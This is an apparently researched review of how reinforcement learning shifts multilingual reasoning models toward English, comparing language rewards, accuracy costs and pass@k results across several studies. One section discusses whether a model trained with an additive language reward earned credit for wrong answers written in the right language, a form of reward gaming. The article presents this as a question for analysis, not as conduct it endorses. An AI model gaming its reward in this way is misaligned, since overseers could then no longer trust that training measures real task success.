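Both rewards mostly worked on questions in the training language. Models with the English reward reasoned in English 90.7% of the time, and models with the native-language reward used the question's language 94.9% of the time. On questions in languages they had not trained on, models trained in a single language with the native-language reward used their training language for 51.0% of answers, the question's language for 35.0% and English for 9.0%. Reinforcement learning can therefore also spread languages other than English beyond the training questions. For example, a model trained to reason in Thai might answer a Korean question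 in Thai.

On languages seen in training, reasoning in English scored an average of 2.8 points higher. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese and German. On unseen languages, the gap averaged 4.0 points, probably in part because the native-reward models often reasoned in a language they had not been trained to reason in.

Apple varied the language of both the questions and the reasoning, so its results can separate their effects. The table shows the average improvement, in percentage points, of the three Qwen3 base models across all eleven languages on tasks they were not trained on.

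| Training questions | Rewarded reasoning | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 21.2 | 29.8 | 28.0 |
| German | English | 22.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| German | German | 19.9 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
| Swahili | English | 21.6 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| Swahili | Swahili | 16.2 | 24.1 | 19.9 |

When these models reasoned in English, German or Swahili training questions were about as useful as English ones, changing the improvement by between −0.4 and +1.5 points. The language of reasoning had a larger effect. On German questions, reasoning in German instead of English reduced the improvement by 2.1 to 2.6 points. Reasoning in Swahili reduced it by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

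This supports drift as the explanation for the Westlake result. Huang's English-trained model still answered German questions in German, so it missed the benefit of English reasoning. Apple's English-reward models used English for about nine in ten answers, even when the questions were in unseen languages, which would remove most of that disadvantage. The remaining differences between question languages could be chance, because they are small and Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once.

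### Runs that moved away from English

The English reward failed in eight of the 50 pairs of runs used for the average comparison. Six of these failures were on the smaller Gemma model and two were on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The table shows five of the eight failures.

| Model and question language | Question's language before training | English before training | Question's language after training | English after training |
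|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B, Chinese | 5.8% | 78.1% | 80.4% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 1B, German | 25.6% | 56.9% | 92.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 1B, Telugu | 7.2% | 62.1% | 86.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Chinese | 51.1% | 24.0% | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Japanese | 49.5% | 23.8% | 96.4% | 1.7% |

The Gemma models started out reasoning mostly in English and earned extra reward for it, but ended up reasoning in the question's language. With the right format, a correct answer earned 2 points in English and 1.5 in the question's language. Reasoning in the question's language would therefore have had to succeed at least a third more often than reasoning in English for the reward to favour it. It may have done so on these puzzles, which contain little English text. A fault in how the training program recognised English could also have produced this result, but only if it did not affect Spanish and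 Swahili questions, for which the same Gemma model did switch to English.

If the rewards worked as intended, these runs are evidence against a general tendency to drift toward English. Removing the bonus for English would have favored the question's language even more, so rewarding only correctness would probably not have produced drift to English either.

The switch doesn't seem to have made the models more accurate in the end. The two Qwen3 runs improved by an average of 26.5 and 27.6 points on unseen tasks, close to the corresponding native-reward runs. When the same model was trained on other languages and learned to reason in English, most runs improved by about 30 points. Training may have reinforced whichever language worked better on the easy puzzles at the start, leaving too few English rollouts to reinforce English later, when it would have worked better.

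The main comparison leaves out these eight pairs, because both models in each pair reasoned in the same language. Including them lowers the average advantage of English on seen languages from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### Transfer between languages

With the English reward, training in any of the eleven languages raised scores in every other language by at least 17 points, averaged over all nine models, on the kinds of task used in training. Training on Spanish questions raised French scores by 24.6 points, only one point less than training on French questions did. English was often not the best training language for improving scores in other languages. For Qwen3-8B, Bengali was the best training language for Chinese questions, apart from Chinese itself.

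Swahili scores depended more on practice in the language. Training on Swahili questions raised them by 32.2 points, compared with 17.3 for English questions, 20.5 for Telugu questions (the next best single language) and 20.7 for a mixture of all eleven languages. All of these runs used the English reward, so the model probably needed practice in understanding Swahili questions.

Training in the test language mattered less on new kinds of puzzle. Training on Thai questions improved German scores by 9.1 points, slightly more than the 8.7 points from training on German questions.

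Improvement can spread between languages even when the model doesn't reason in English. When the largest Qwen3 base model learned to reason in Swahili, its scores on unseen tasks rose by 17.5 points in English and 20.1 in German. Some of this improvement may have had little to do with reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter base model's score on easy maths rose from about 17% to 78%, and part of such a large jump probably came from learning to present answers in the required form, which would help in every language.

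### Losses on hard maths

The Qwen3 models that had already been trained further after pre-training improved on the puzzles and slightly on easy maths, but got much worse at PolyMath's three harder levels. With the English reward, they lost an average of 12.0 to 15.7 points in the language of their training questions and 14.3 to 20.7 in other languages. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in other languages fell from about 39% to 18%.

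The next table shows the average change on hard maths across 18 languages. Dashes mark combinations the researchers didn't train, because the model almost never reasoned in that language before training.

| Training questions | Rewarded reasoning | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | −2.4 | −4.2 | −3.9 |
| Spanish | English | −7.2 | −19.2 | −8.6 |
| German | English | −13.4 | −22.6 | −12.7 |
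| Russian | English | −13.4 | −27.9 | −17.4 |
| Telugu | English | −23.0 | −18.5 | −28.5 |
| All eleven languages | English | −12.8 | −22.4 | −8.9 |
| German | German | – | – | −22.7 |
| Russian | Russian | – | – | −26.4 |

English reasoning alone can't have caused these losses. The reward favoured English reasoning in the first six rows, but models trained on English questions lost only 2.4 to 4.2 points. With English reasoning held constant, the largest model lost 3.9 to 28.5 points, depending on the language of the questions. Mixing a few English questions into the training set reduced the loss much less than using only English questions.

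The 4-billion-parameter model also got worse at hard maths questions in English. It lost 35.4 points after training on German questions with the English reward, and 6.7 points after training on English questions.

Models usually lost more points when they reasoned in the question's language than when they reasoned in English. For the largest model, the difference was 10 points with German questions and 9 with Russian ones. With Chinese questions, the smallest model lost 15.1 points under the English reward and 23.1 under the Chinese one. Across all the unseen tasks, however, the largest model lost slightly more with Chinese questions when it reasoned in English (10.8 points) than when it reasoned in Chinese (10.0).

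A narrower loss appeared on puzzles that involve English words, such as counting letters or sorting a list. After training on Swahili questions, Qwen3-4B scored 19.2 points lower on the English versions of these puzzles but 6.6 points higher on the Swahili versions. Training on Telugu questions had a similar effect. Training rewarded English reasoning in both cases, so this loss also seems to come from the training questions.

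In other cases the reasoning language clearly caused the drop in scores. Training the smaller Gemma model to reason in Swahili, or the larger one to reason in Bengali, lowered scores on easy maths below those of the original model. Training on the same questions with the English reward raised them.

Dobler and colleagues compare these losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older skills. Their runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model, and they suggest that adding one might reduce the losses, though it could also limit improvement. They also used the same training settings for every model, so tuning the settings for each one might remove some of the losses. The Qwen3 base models, which had less skill at hard maths to lose, improved by 6.5 to 17.2 points.

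### Why the two estimates of the cost differ

Huang's German-trained model lost 9.4 points on average when it had to stay in the question's language, and NAVER's Llama runs lost seven to nine points when they stayed in Ukrainian. In Apple's study, reasoning in the native language lowered scores by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. Part of Huang's average loss comes from languages the model had not practised reasoning in, such as Japanese, where its accuracy fell by 18.5 points.

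The gap remains even when only questions in the training language are counted. Huang's German-trained model lost 11.4 points on German questions. In Apple's study, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on German questions with either German or English reasoning. On German test questions, the version trained with German reasoning scored 1.0 point lower on easy maths and 3.2 points lower on hard maths than the version trained with English reasoning.

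The amount of training is also an unlikely explanation. Dobler and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls less in their study because earlier researchers gave models little or no training in the language they had to reason in. But Huang's MMath500 runs went through about 45,000 problems three times, while each Apple run used 32,000 questions.

A better explanation is that Huang's model was much weaker in German. Before training, it solved three times as many MMath500 questions in English as in German. Apple's results show a similar relationship, with larger drops in accuracy in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and double-digit drops on easy maths for the smaller Gemma model in Spanish, Thai and Swahili. The rewards also differ, since only Huang's could be higher for a wrong German answer than for a right English one.

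Apple's choice of tests also lowers its average. The tests include 13 kinds of puzzle that Dobler and colleagues selected for being too difficult for a 14-billion-parameter model. The smallest Qwen3 base model improved by only about 0.1 points on these puzzles with either reward, so the puzzles could hardly show a difference between reasoning languages.

Requiring a model to use a language in at least 2.5% of its initial answers probably lowers the estimate further, because it excludes cases where the model has almost stopped using the language. Going back to the language may be most harmful in those cases. The further-trained Qwen3 models and SmolLM3 met the threshold for few languages besides Chinese, so the average comparison is based on five of the nine models (the three Qwen3 base models and the two Gemma models).

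Apple also had no runs with a correctness-only reward. Every run rewarded reasoning in either English or the question's language, so the study can compare the results of each but can't show which language a model would reason in without that reward. Huang's main runs do show this, but only for a few models and training languages. Adding correctness-only runs to Apple's design would show whether models drift to English mainly on questions in the languages where English reasoning gives the largest advantage.

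## A Qwen3 model that lost and kept its languages under different rewards

Li and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, made the comparison that Apple's study lacks. They took one model that reasoned in the language of each question and continued its training separately with a correctness-only reward and with a language reward. With the correctness-only reward, nearly all of the non-English reasoning moved into English. The language reward prevented this. The two resulting models were about equally accurate, which is some evidence against the idea that models adopt English because it scores higher.

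Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics. They tested it as released, again after supervised fine-tuning, and again after reinforcement learning. Each test used the same 70 competition problems, 30 from the 2026 AIME and 40 from the AMC, an easier American contest. The problems came in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, and the model wrote 16 answers to each problem in each language.

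### Correct, in the right language and finished

An answer counts as a success in this study only if it meets three conditions at once:

J = C ∧ L ∧ T

C means the final answer is correct, L means at least half of the reasoning is in the requested language, and T means the model finished. The symbol ∧ means "and". An answer fails T if it reaches the limit of 24,576 tokens, or if it repeats itself so much that a compression program can shrink it to less than 15% of its original size. Li and colleagues check the conditions on each answer because separate averages can mislead. If 60% of answers are correct and 40% are in the right language, the share that meet both conditions could be anything from 0% to 40%.

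The table gives averages for the five languages other than English.

| Stage | Correct | In the requested language | Unfinished | All three conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| After correctness-only reinforcement learning | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| After reinforcement learning with a language reward | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

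The 39.8% in the first row averages rates that differ sharply by language. The released model reasoned in Chinese for 99.6% of its answers to Chinese problems and in Russian for 99.2% of its answers to Russian ones. The rate was 0.1% for Spanish and zero for French and Arabic. The model understood the Spanish, French and Arabic problems well enough to solve more than 90% of those in each language at least once in 16 attempts. But it reasoned about them almost entirely in English, although it was prompted, in the language of the problem, to reason only in that language.

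The larger Qwen3-8B also reasoned in English on Spanish, French and Arabic problems, and it used Russian for only 34.6% of its answers to Russian problems. Alibaba's training may have caused this pattern, but Li and colleagues had only the finished models, so they can't show when it arose.

### What fine-tuning repaired and what it broke

For the supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues took English solutions from a public collection and had a larger Qwen model translate five-sixths of them, giving about 7,000 solutions in each language. Language adherence rose to at least 98.4% in every language, but accuracy fell by about 15 points.

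The change of language doesn't seem to have caused most of that fall. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model only on English solutions, it lost about as much accuracy on English problems as the multilingual one did. About 18.5% of the original solutions had wrong final answers, which probably contributed, but the 8-billion-parameter model still lost accuracy when they filtered those solutions out. They think the fine-tuning overwrote some of Alibaba's mathematical training.

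The copy trained only on English solutions still reasoned in Chinese and Russian when the problems were in those languages, and nearly all of its correct answers were in the right language. Imitating English solutions to English problems was therefore not enough to make the model switch to English on Chinese and Russian questions.

Multilingual fine-tuning also raised the share of unfinished answers from 4.7% to 21.1% in the five languages other than English, while in English the share fell from 6.8% to 3.2%. After fine-tuning, the share was about 12% in Spanish, 13% in French, 21% in Chinese, 28% in Russian and 32% in Arabic. Most of the new failures were endless loops. In one response to a problem about pouring orange juice into four glasses, the model repeated the same Arabic sentence 442 times and never reached an answer.

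### Three rewards

Li and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model with PPO on 16,754 maths problems, spread evenly across the six languages. They used three rewards:

R_corr = C

R_add = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × ℓ

R_gate = C × (0.7 + 0.3 × ℓ)

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the text is in the target language. The correctness-only run used R_corr throughout. The other run used the additive reward, R_add, for the first 200 steps and then the gated reward, R_gate, which gives wrong answers no credit for language. For a Spanish question, the rewards are as follows.

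| Answer | Correctness only | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in Spanish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, in English | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, in Spanish | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every run also penalized very long answers. The penalty grew over the last 2,048 tokens before the length limit, to a maximum of one point, so an answer that looped until the limit scored worse than an ordinary wrong one.

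After correctness-only training, the model never correctly answered a Spanish, French or Arabic problem in the problem's own language, and almost never did so for Russian. But for 70% of the Chinese problems, at least one of the 16 answers was correct, finished and in Chinese. Since the model almost never answered in the other four languages, the 8.7% average implies that roughly 40% of its answers to Chinese problems were still in Chinese.

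Li and colleagues describe this as a return to English. That fits Spanish, French and Arabic, where the released model had reasoned in English before the fine-tuning. It doesn't fit Russian, where the released model had reasoned in Russian almost every time. For Russian, correctness-only training therefore went beyond undoing the fine-tuning and produced a drift to English that this model had not shown at any earlier stage.

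### What equal accuracy implies

If English reasoning had worked better throughout, the correctness-only model should have finished with the higher score. NAVER's Llama model scored seven to nine points higher on Ukrainian questions when it could switch to English, and Huang's German-trained model scored about nine points higher on average. The Luxembourg model led by 0.4 points, so English seems unlikely to have given a lasting advantage here.

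A temporary advantage for English would still have been enough to cause the drift, because once a model writes almost everything in English, a correctness-only reward does little to move it back. Equal accuracy at the end is to be expected if English led early on and the other languages could have caught up with practice, as they did in the run with the language reward.

Unequal training might also have hidden a loss of accuracy from the language reward. The correctness-only run used 22,400 questions, counting repeats, while the language-reward run used at least 57,600 and had a shorter length limit for most of its training. But neither run raised accuracy above the fine-tuned model's 61.4%, so there is little sign that the extra training made up for such a loss.

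Li and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, and 70 problems are too few to rule out a difference of a few points in accuracy. Fourteen of the 70 also appear in the reinforcement learning data, though excluding them barely changes the comparison. These weaknesses could not plausibly account for the 91-point gap in language adherence, but they matter much more for the claim that the two models were equally accurate.

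### Whether loops gave English its early lead

The loops could plausibly have caused a temporary advantage. This is an inference from the figures, because Li and colleagues don't report how often English and non-English answers succeeded during training.

After fine-tuning, the model answered about 72% of English problems correctly, compared with 61.4% of problems in the other languages. Unfinished answers account for the whole gap. Among finished answers, about 74% of those to English problems were correct, and about 76% of those to non-English problems. The model may have looped mostly on hard problems, which would leave easier ones among the finished answers and raise the non-English figure.

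The length penalty would have widened the gap between English and the other languages. If every unfinished answer had lost a full point, the average reward on these problems would have been about 0.69 in English and 0.40 in the other languages. That is an upper limit on the penalty's effect, because some looping answers stop before they reach the length limit. An occasional English answer to an Arabic problem would then have scored, on average, well above the Arabic answers, a third of which failed to finish.

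Two results count against this explanation. Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the loops, but accuracy didn't rise. In the run with the language reward, finished but wrong answers in the right language rose from 18% to 39% of all answers, so many of the looping answers seem to have become ordinary wrong ones. Perhaps the model loops mainly on problems it can't solve anyway. Answering those problems in English would still have brought a higher reward, because a short wrong answer avoids the length penalty. Or fixing the loops may have helped, but something else in the training cancelled the gain. The share of English problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 94.3% to 81.4% in the correctness-only run and to 85.7% in the run with the language reward.

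The differences between languages are harder to explain, since Chinese survived best even though Chinese answers looped more often than Spanish or French ones. The released model's behavior may have mattered, because it had always reasoned in English on Spanish and French problems and never needed to on Chinese ones. Reasoning in English could also have spread from Arabic, where loops were most common, to languages where switching to English helped less.

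Saved copies of the model from the first few hundred steps could resolve much of this. If the reasoning moved to English while loops were common, and the move slowed once the loops were gone, loops would be a likely cause. A more direct test would first remove the loops by training with the language reward, then continue with a correctness-only reward. If the model stayed in its languages, English would have had no advantage other than avoiding loops.

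### Rewarding wrong answers for their language

The additive reward gives 0.3 points to a wrong answer in the right language. Wrong answers received 63.1% of all positive reward in the rollouts recorded at the end of the additive phase, and their share reached 92% at one point early in the phase. Li and colleagues conclude that the model was earning the language credit without solving the problems, and they introduced the gated reward to stop this. The gated reward multiplies by C, which gives every wrong answer zero reward, so the share necessarily fell to zero.

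The 63.1% could arise even if the model had not learned to exploit the reward. Suppose a model writes every answer in the target language and gets 15% of them right. For every 100 answers, it earns 15 points for the correct ones and 85 × 0.3 = 25.5 points for the wrong ones, so 63% of its reward comes from wrong answers even if its behaviour never changes.

A reward that every answer receives also has little effect on training. PPO compares each reward with the one its second model predicted, so if all the answers to a question earn the same 0.3 for language, that 0.3 cancels out. The fine-tuned model already used the right language 99.4% of the time. The additive reward is riskier for a model that still mixes languages, as NAVER's proportional reward was.

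The test results don't show that gating helped. After the additive phase, the model met all three conditions at least once in 16 attempts on 83.4% of the problems, compared with 81.7% after the gated phase. During training, the share of rollouts that were correct and in the target language rose from 20.5% late in the additive phase to 43.8% late in the gated phase. But the gated phase lasted much longer and went through the training problems about three times, so memorization may explain part of the increase.

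Gating also protects a language less when the model is weak in it. With the additive reward, English earns a higher reward only if the model's success rate in English is more than 43 percentage points higher (0.3 / 0.7). With the gated reward, the success rate in English has to be more than about 1.43 times as high (1 / 0.7). If the model is right 60% of the time in a language, gating favors English only once the model is right about 86% of the time in English. If it is right 10% of the time, a little over 14% in English is enough, compared with 53% under the additive reward. Gating could therefore fail in the languages where drift is most likely, unless fine-tuning has first made the model reasonably good at reasoning in them.

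### The question's language against an explicit instruction

A user might write a question in English and ask for the reasoning in Arabic. Li and colleagues tested this with 30 English problems, each followed by an instruction in the target language to reason in that language. The table shows how often the model reasoned in the requested language.

| Stage | Chinese | Spanish | French | Arabic | Russian |
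|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 94.2% |
| After reinforcement learning with a language reward | 0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 9.2% |

The effect is clearest in Chinese. The same fine-tuned model reasoned in Chinese 99.9% of the time when the problem was in Chinese, and never when the problem was in English. It seems to have learned to match the problem's language and ignore the instruction about which language to use. In the training data, the problem and the instruction were always in the same language, so the model never had to distinguish them.

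Russian was the exception after fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. Reinforcement learning then removed most of the difference between Russian and the other languages. A language reward can therefore keep a model using the language of the question while making it less responsive to requests for another language.

### A Greek model that stayed in Greek

The 2026 study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, of the Greek company Sophea AI, is the main counterexample to the Luxembourg result. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 36 billion parameters that uses about 4 billion for each token. None of its 5,156 chains of thought on Greek questions were at least 90% Greek before fine-tuning, compared with 97.98% afterward.

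They then used GRPO with several rewards, and set the criteria for success before training began. One version rewarded a correct answer, the requested format and finishing within the length limit, with no term for language. Two others rewarded using the right language.

| Reward | Chains of thought at least 90% Greek |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 97.98% |
| Random numbers | 98.06% |
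| Correctness, format and finishing | 98.22% |
| The same, plus the language of the reasoning | 98.02% |
| The same, plus obeying instructions about language | 98.27% |

So the run that gave 98.22% did not reward the model for using a particular language, even though some of the training prompts specified one. All the differences in the table amount to a few answers in a thousand, and there was no language drift for a language reward to correct.

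The training was strong enough to change the model's behaviour in other ways. The share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, while a random reward left it at 22.1%. But the run was short, with 16,000 rollouts compared with about 179,000 in the Luxembourg correctness-only run, and NAVER's Llama also looked stable in Ukrainian for its first 100 steps. The run also trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of the whole model.

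A shortage of English rollouts is a weaker explanation. About 2% of the Greek model's answers fell below the 90% threshold before reinforcement learning. The Luxembourg model strayed from the requested language even less often, though by a looser standard, and it still drifted toward English. But it also had many more rollouts, which gave it far more chances to produce English.

The most likely reason is that English had little advantage. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared Greek and English reasoning on the same questions, keeping the answer language fixed, and found a difference of 1.4 points, well within the noise. They ran this test on an earlier version of the fine-tuned model, so it is only indirect evidence about the model they later trained. The length limit of 1,536 tokens should have helped English a little, since Greek takes more tokens per word. They also measured the reasoning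 language with greedy decoding, which could hide a small rise in the probability of English.

The model's accuracy was 77.2% both with and without the language reward. However, when the researchers repeated one of their fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, the scores ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%, so a drop of several points could easily go unnoticed in single runs like these.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos released the version with both language terms in 2026 as Sophea-Qwen3.6-v1.1, with a report that describes the language reward. The reward for obeying instructions had a modest effect. Compliance with instructions to reason in English about a Greek question rose from 44.8% to 53.9%, short of the researchers' 60% target. Compliance with instructions to reason in Greek about an English question rose from 83.7% to 85.7%. The Luxembourg model almost never obeyed instructions to reason in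 a language other than the question's, but Sophea's results show that the question's language doesn't always outweigh an instruction. Two Nvidia models with the same Greek fine-tuning switched to Greek on request about 90% of the time and never switched to English.

### Accuracy under other language rewards

The French company Mistral used a language reward to train Magistral, a reasoning model it released in 2025. According to its *Magistral* report, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian in early runs without a language constraint. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages, and added 0.1 to the reward when a classifier found that the question, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. On AIME 2024, Magistral Medium scored 73.6% in English and between 63.7% and 69.3% in the other six. These scores don't show whether the language reward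 reduced accuracy, because they compare languages within a single model trained with that reward.

In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) changed the reasoning language of two models that had reasoned only in English. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each of four languages, using about 2.5 million translated examples per language. They then applied reinforcement learning with reward weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for reasoning in the target language. The two rewards were added together, so a response with a wrong answer could still earn the language reward. After training, every copy reasoned in its target language 100% of the time. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, three in maths and science and three in reading and general knowledge.

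| Language | SmolLM3-3B: original | Fine-tuned | Final | OpenThinker3-7B: original | Fine-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5% | 55.8% | 63.7% | 59.9% | 42.6% | 60.7% |
| Italian | 64.9% | 64.6% | 70.2% | 63.3% | 44.2% | 64.7% |
| Spanish | 66.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 69.9% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| French | 64.5% | 60.9% | 61.8% | 67.9% | 45.4% | 58.7% |

In German and Italian, the final models matched or beat the originals. Gurgurov and colleagues write that the Spanish and French models recovered most of what they had lost during fine-tuning, but the table supports this only for OpenThinker3 in French. In Spanish, OpenThinker3 regained about 6 of the 18 points it had lost. Its losses were largest in maths and science, where its Spanish score fell from 69.2% to 48.4%.

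The German and Italian results are encouraging, but they don't show that reasoning in those languages doesn't lower scores, because the original models had none of this extra training. A copy that went through the same two stages in English and then answered the German questions might have scored even higher.

In *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the downside of a language reward, because they trained the same model on the same questions with and without one. Their own method, LANG, uses the strictest reward in these studies. An answer earns 1 point if it is correct, properly formatted and in the question's language, and 0 otherwise, so a correct English answer to a question in another language earns nothing.

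Because the reward is so strict, a model that is weak in Thai may rarely earn any on Thai questions, and without reward it has nothing to learn from. LANG therefore adds hints to the prompt, starting with a complete worked solution in the question's language. The hints get shorter during training and disappear sooner for languages in which the model is already succeeding. In a pilot study, a model trained with fixed-length hints came to depend on them and did worse on tests without them.

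The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMATH, a set of 374 competition problems in ten languages.

| Training | Correct in any language | Correct and in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| GRPO without a language reward | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| GRPO with a language reward | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| LANG | 29.4% | 28.6% |

The language reward lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, far less than in the NAVER or Huang experiments, and LANG more than recovered the loss. Some of LANG's gain probably came from the worked solutions, which the plain GRPO runs did not use. Giving English-reasoning models hints in English would show how much of the improvement comes from the hints alone. With a 3-billion-parameter model, LANG scored 18.5%, slightly below the 19.0% for GRPO without a language reward.

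The drift measured in the same experiment also depended on the test. On MMATH, the model trained without a language reward answered 31.6% of the French problems correctly, but none of those answers were in French. On PolyMath, it scored 15.9% in French whether or not answers had to be in French to count, so its correct answers there were in French. PolyMath showed heavy drift only in Thai, Bengali and Swahili. Fan and colleagues don't explain the difference. The wording of the prompts is one possible cause, because the untrained model also kept to the question's language far more often on PolyMath than on MMATH.

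## What a model gives up when it reasons only in English

Drift to English usually makes a model more accurate on questions in other languages, as it did for NAVER's Llama model in Ukrainian. The model may still have become narrower, which can mean at least four things that need to be measured separately.

| Possible loss | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on non-English questions | The share of single answers that are correct, whatever language the model reasons in |
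| The range of problems the model can solve | Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct |
| The ability to reason in another language | Language adherence when a prompt asks for or forces that language, and the accuracy of the answers that comply |
| Reasoning the user can read | The share of answers that are correct and reasoned in the user's language |

Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved 94.3% of Swedish competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, but never while reasoning in Swedish. Across ten languages other than English, it solved 89.0% of the problems at least once, but only 15.4% while reasoning in the requested language.

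There is little sign of a general loss of accuracy on non-English questions. The large losses on hard maths in Apple's study depended mainly on the language of the training questions, and polyGRPO's late decline appeared only on English questions. The program that checks answers can also distort measured accuracy. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) reports that an exact-match checker wrongly rejected 64% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers to Japanese MGSM questions because of differences in format and script, compared with 12% for English and 7% for Chinese. With such a checker, a model could appear more accurate after switching to English only because its answers were now in a form the checker accepts.

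### Seventeen languages against seventeen attempts in English

The main evidence that other languages could help a model solve a wider range of problems comes from *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025). They tested three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters on MGSM and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. With human translations, they had each question in 17 languages, including English.

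In the multilingual condition, a model answered each question once in every language. In one English condition, it answered the same question repeatedly with different random seeds, and in another, it answered different paraphrases of the question. The paraphrases test whether varied wording alone produces the benefit. A question counts as solved if any of the k answers is right.

With 17 answers per GPQA question, the multilingual condition produced at least one correct answer for roughly 90% of the questions, about 8 to 10 percentage points more than the English conditions. A single answer was correct only about 45% of the time.

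A model can solve more problems using two languages than using only one, even when it is equally accurate in both. Suppose half the problems in a test are about geometry and half are about counting, and the model's chances of success are as follows.

| Attempts | Geometry | Counting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in English | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| One in Thai | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Two in English, at least one right | 99% | 51% | 75% |
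| One in each language, at least one right | 93% | 93% | 93% |

A second English attempt adds little on geometry, where the first usually succeeds, and often fails again on counting. The Thai attempt is strong where the English one is weak. For any two languages, one attempt in each beats two attempts in the same language, averaged over the two languages, by

½ × mean of (p_E − p_T)²

where p_E and p_T are the chances of solving a given problem in English and Thai. Here that is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, the 18 points between 75% and 93%.

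The model in this example can still solve counting problems in English. With ten English attempts per problem, it would solve about 99% of the problems on the whole test at least once. It would reach the same rate in fewer attempts by using Thai.

### Guessing and choosing among the answers

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing can produce a high score when only one of many attempts has to be right. Random guessing would produce at least one right answer 68% of the time in four attempts and 99% in 17. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 17 times in English, random guesses in 16 other languages would almost certainly include the right one. Some of the multilingual gain could therefore come from scattered answers in languages in which the model reasons badly.

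The table shows results for four attempts on GPQA, averaged over the possible sets of four languages or four English answers.

| Four attempts | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same English question: at least one right | 65.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% |
| English paraphrases: at least one right | 66.7% | 68.7% | 71.1% |
| Four languages: at least one right | 70.0% | 70.2% | 75.5% |
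| Same English question: majority vote | 53.6% | 49.8% | 62.9% |
| English paraphrases: majority vote | 52.8% | 51.6% | 59.9% |
| Four languages: majority vote | 51.7% | 48.8% | 60.0% |

Most of these scores for "at least one right" are close to the 68% that guessing would give. The models are clearly not guessing, since a majority vote gets about half or more of the questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing. But they tend to repeat their mistakes, which makes it less likely that at least one answer is right.

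A user needs one answer, and the multilingual advantage disappeared when Gao and colleagues chose that answer by majority vote. Other languages help most on questions where only a few languages lead to the right answer, and on those questions the right answer is outvoted. Adding more languages made the vote less accurate.

Asking each model to judge its own answers helped only R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The judges seemed to favour widely used languages regardless of whether the answer was right. Llama, for example, chose the Swahili answer 10.8% of the time when it was correct and 15.0% when it was wrong. *Best-of-L* reports more success with a reward model trained to rank answers across languages. This improved maths performance more than ranking within a single language did, and English benefited too. The extra correct answers are therefore at least partly usable, but finding them required a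 second trained model.

Maths problems without answer options test a model's range better than multiple-choice questions do. In *ExpLang* (2026), Gao, Huang and colleagues compared 12 English attempts with one attempt in each of 12 other languages, using three sizes of Qwen3 on three sets of maths problems. The non-English attempts were less accurate on average in eight of the nine comparisons. But taken together, they solved more problems at least once in eight of the nine, by about 2 to 7 points.

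The length limit may explain part of that gain. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, and the English ones averaged more than 4,000 on the two harder sets, so many were probably cut off before reaching a result. The non-English attempts were slightly shorter. Between a quarter and a half of them were also not in the requested language, so the comparison is not purely between English and other languages.

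A model asked a question in one language may reason in another. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested models on AIME problems in Portuguese and Turkish, and found that switching on their thinking mode moved all the reasoning behind correct answers out of the question's language. In that mode, a pass@64 score on Turkish questions measures how well a model understands Turkish, but is little evidence of how well it reasons in Turkish.

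### Whether training in English removes the other languages

These comparisons show what other languages could add to English when a model reasons. They compare ways of sampling from the same model, so they can't show that it has lost an ability. Detecting a loss would require testing the model before and after training.

*ExpLang* further trained Qwen3-4B, which reasons in English by default, with GRPO on English maths problems. Before and after this training, the researchers used a prefix to push the model's reasoning into 12 other languages.

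| Test | Reasoning in the requested language: before | After | Accuracy when it complied: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.3% | 66.2% | 73.8% | 87.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 71.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 23.9% |
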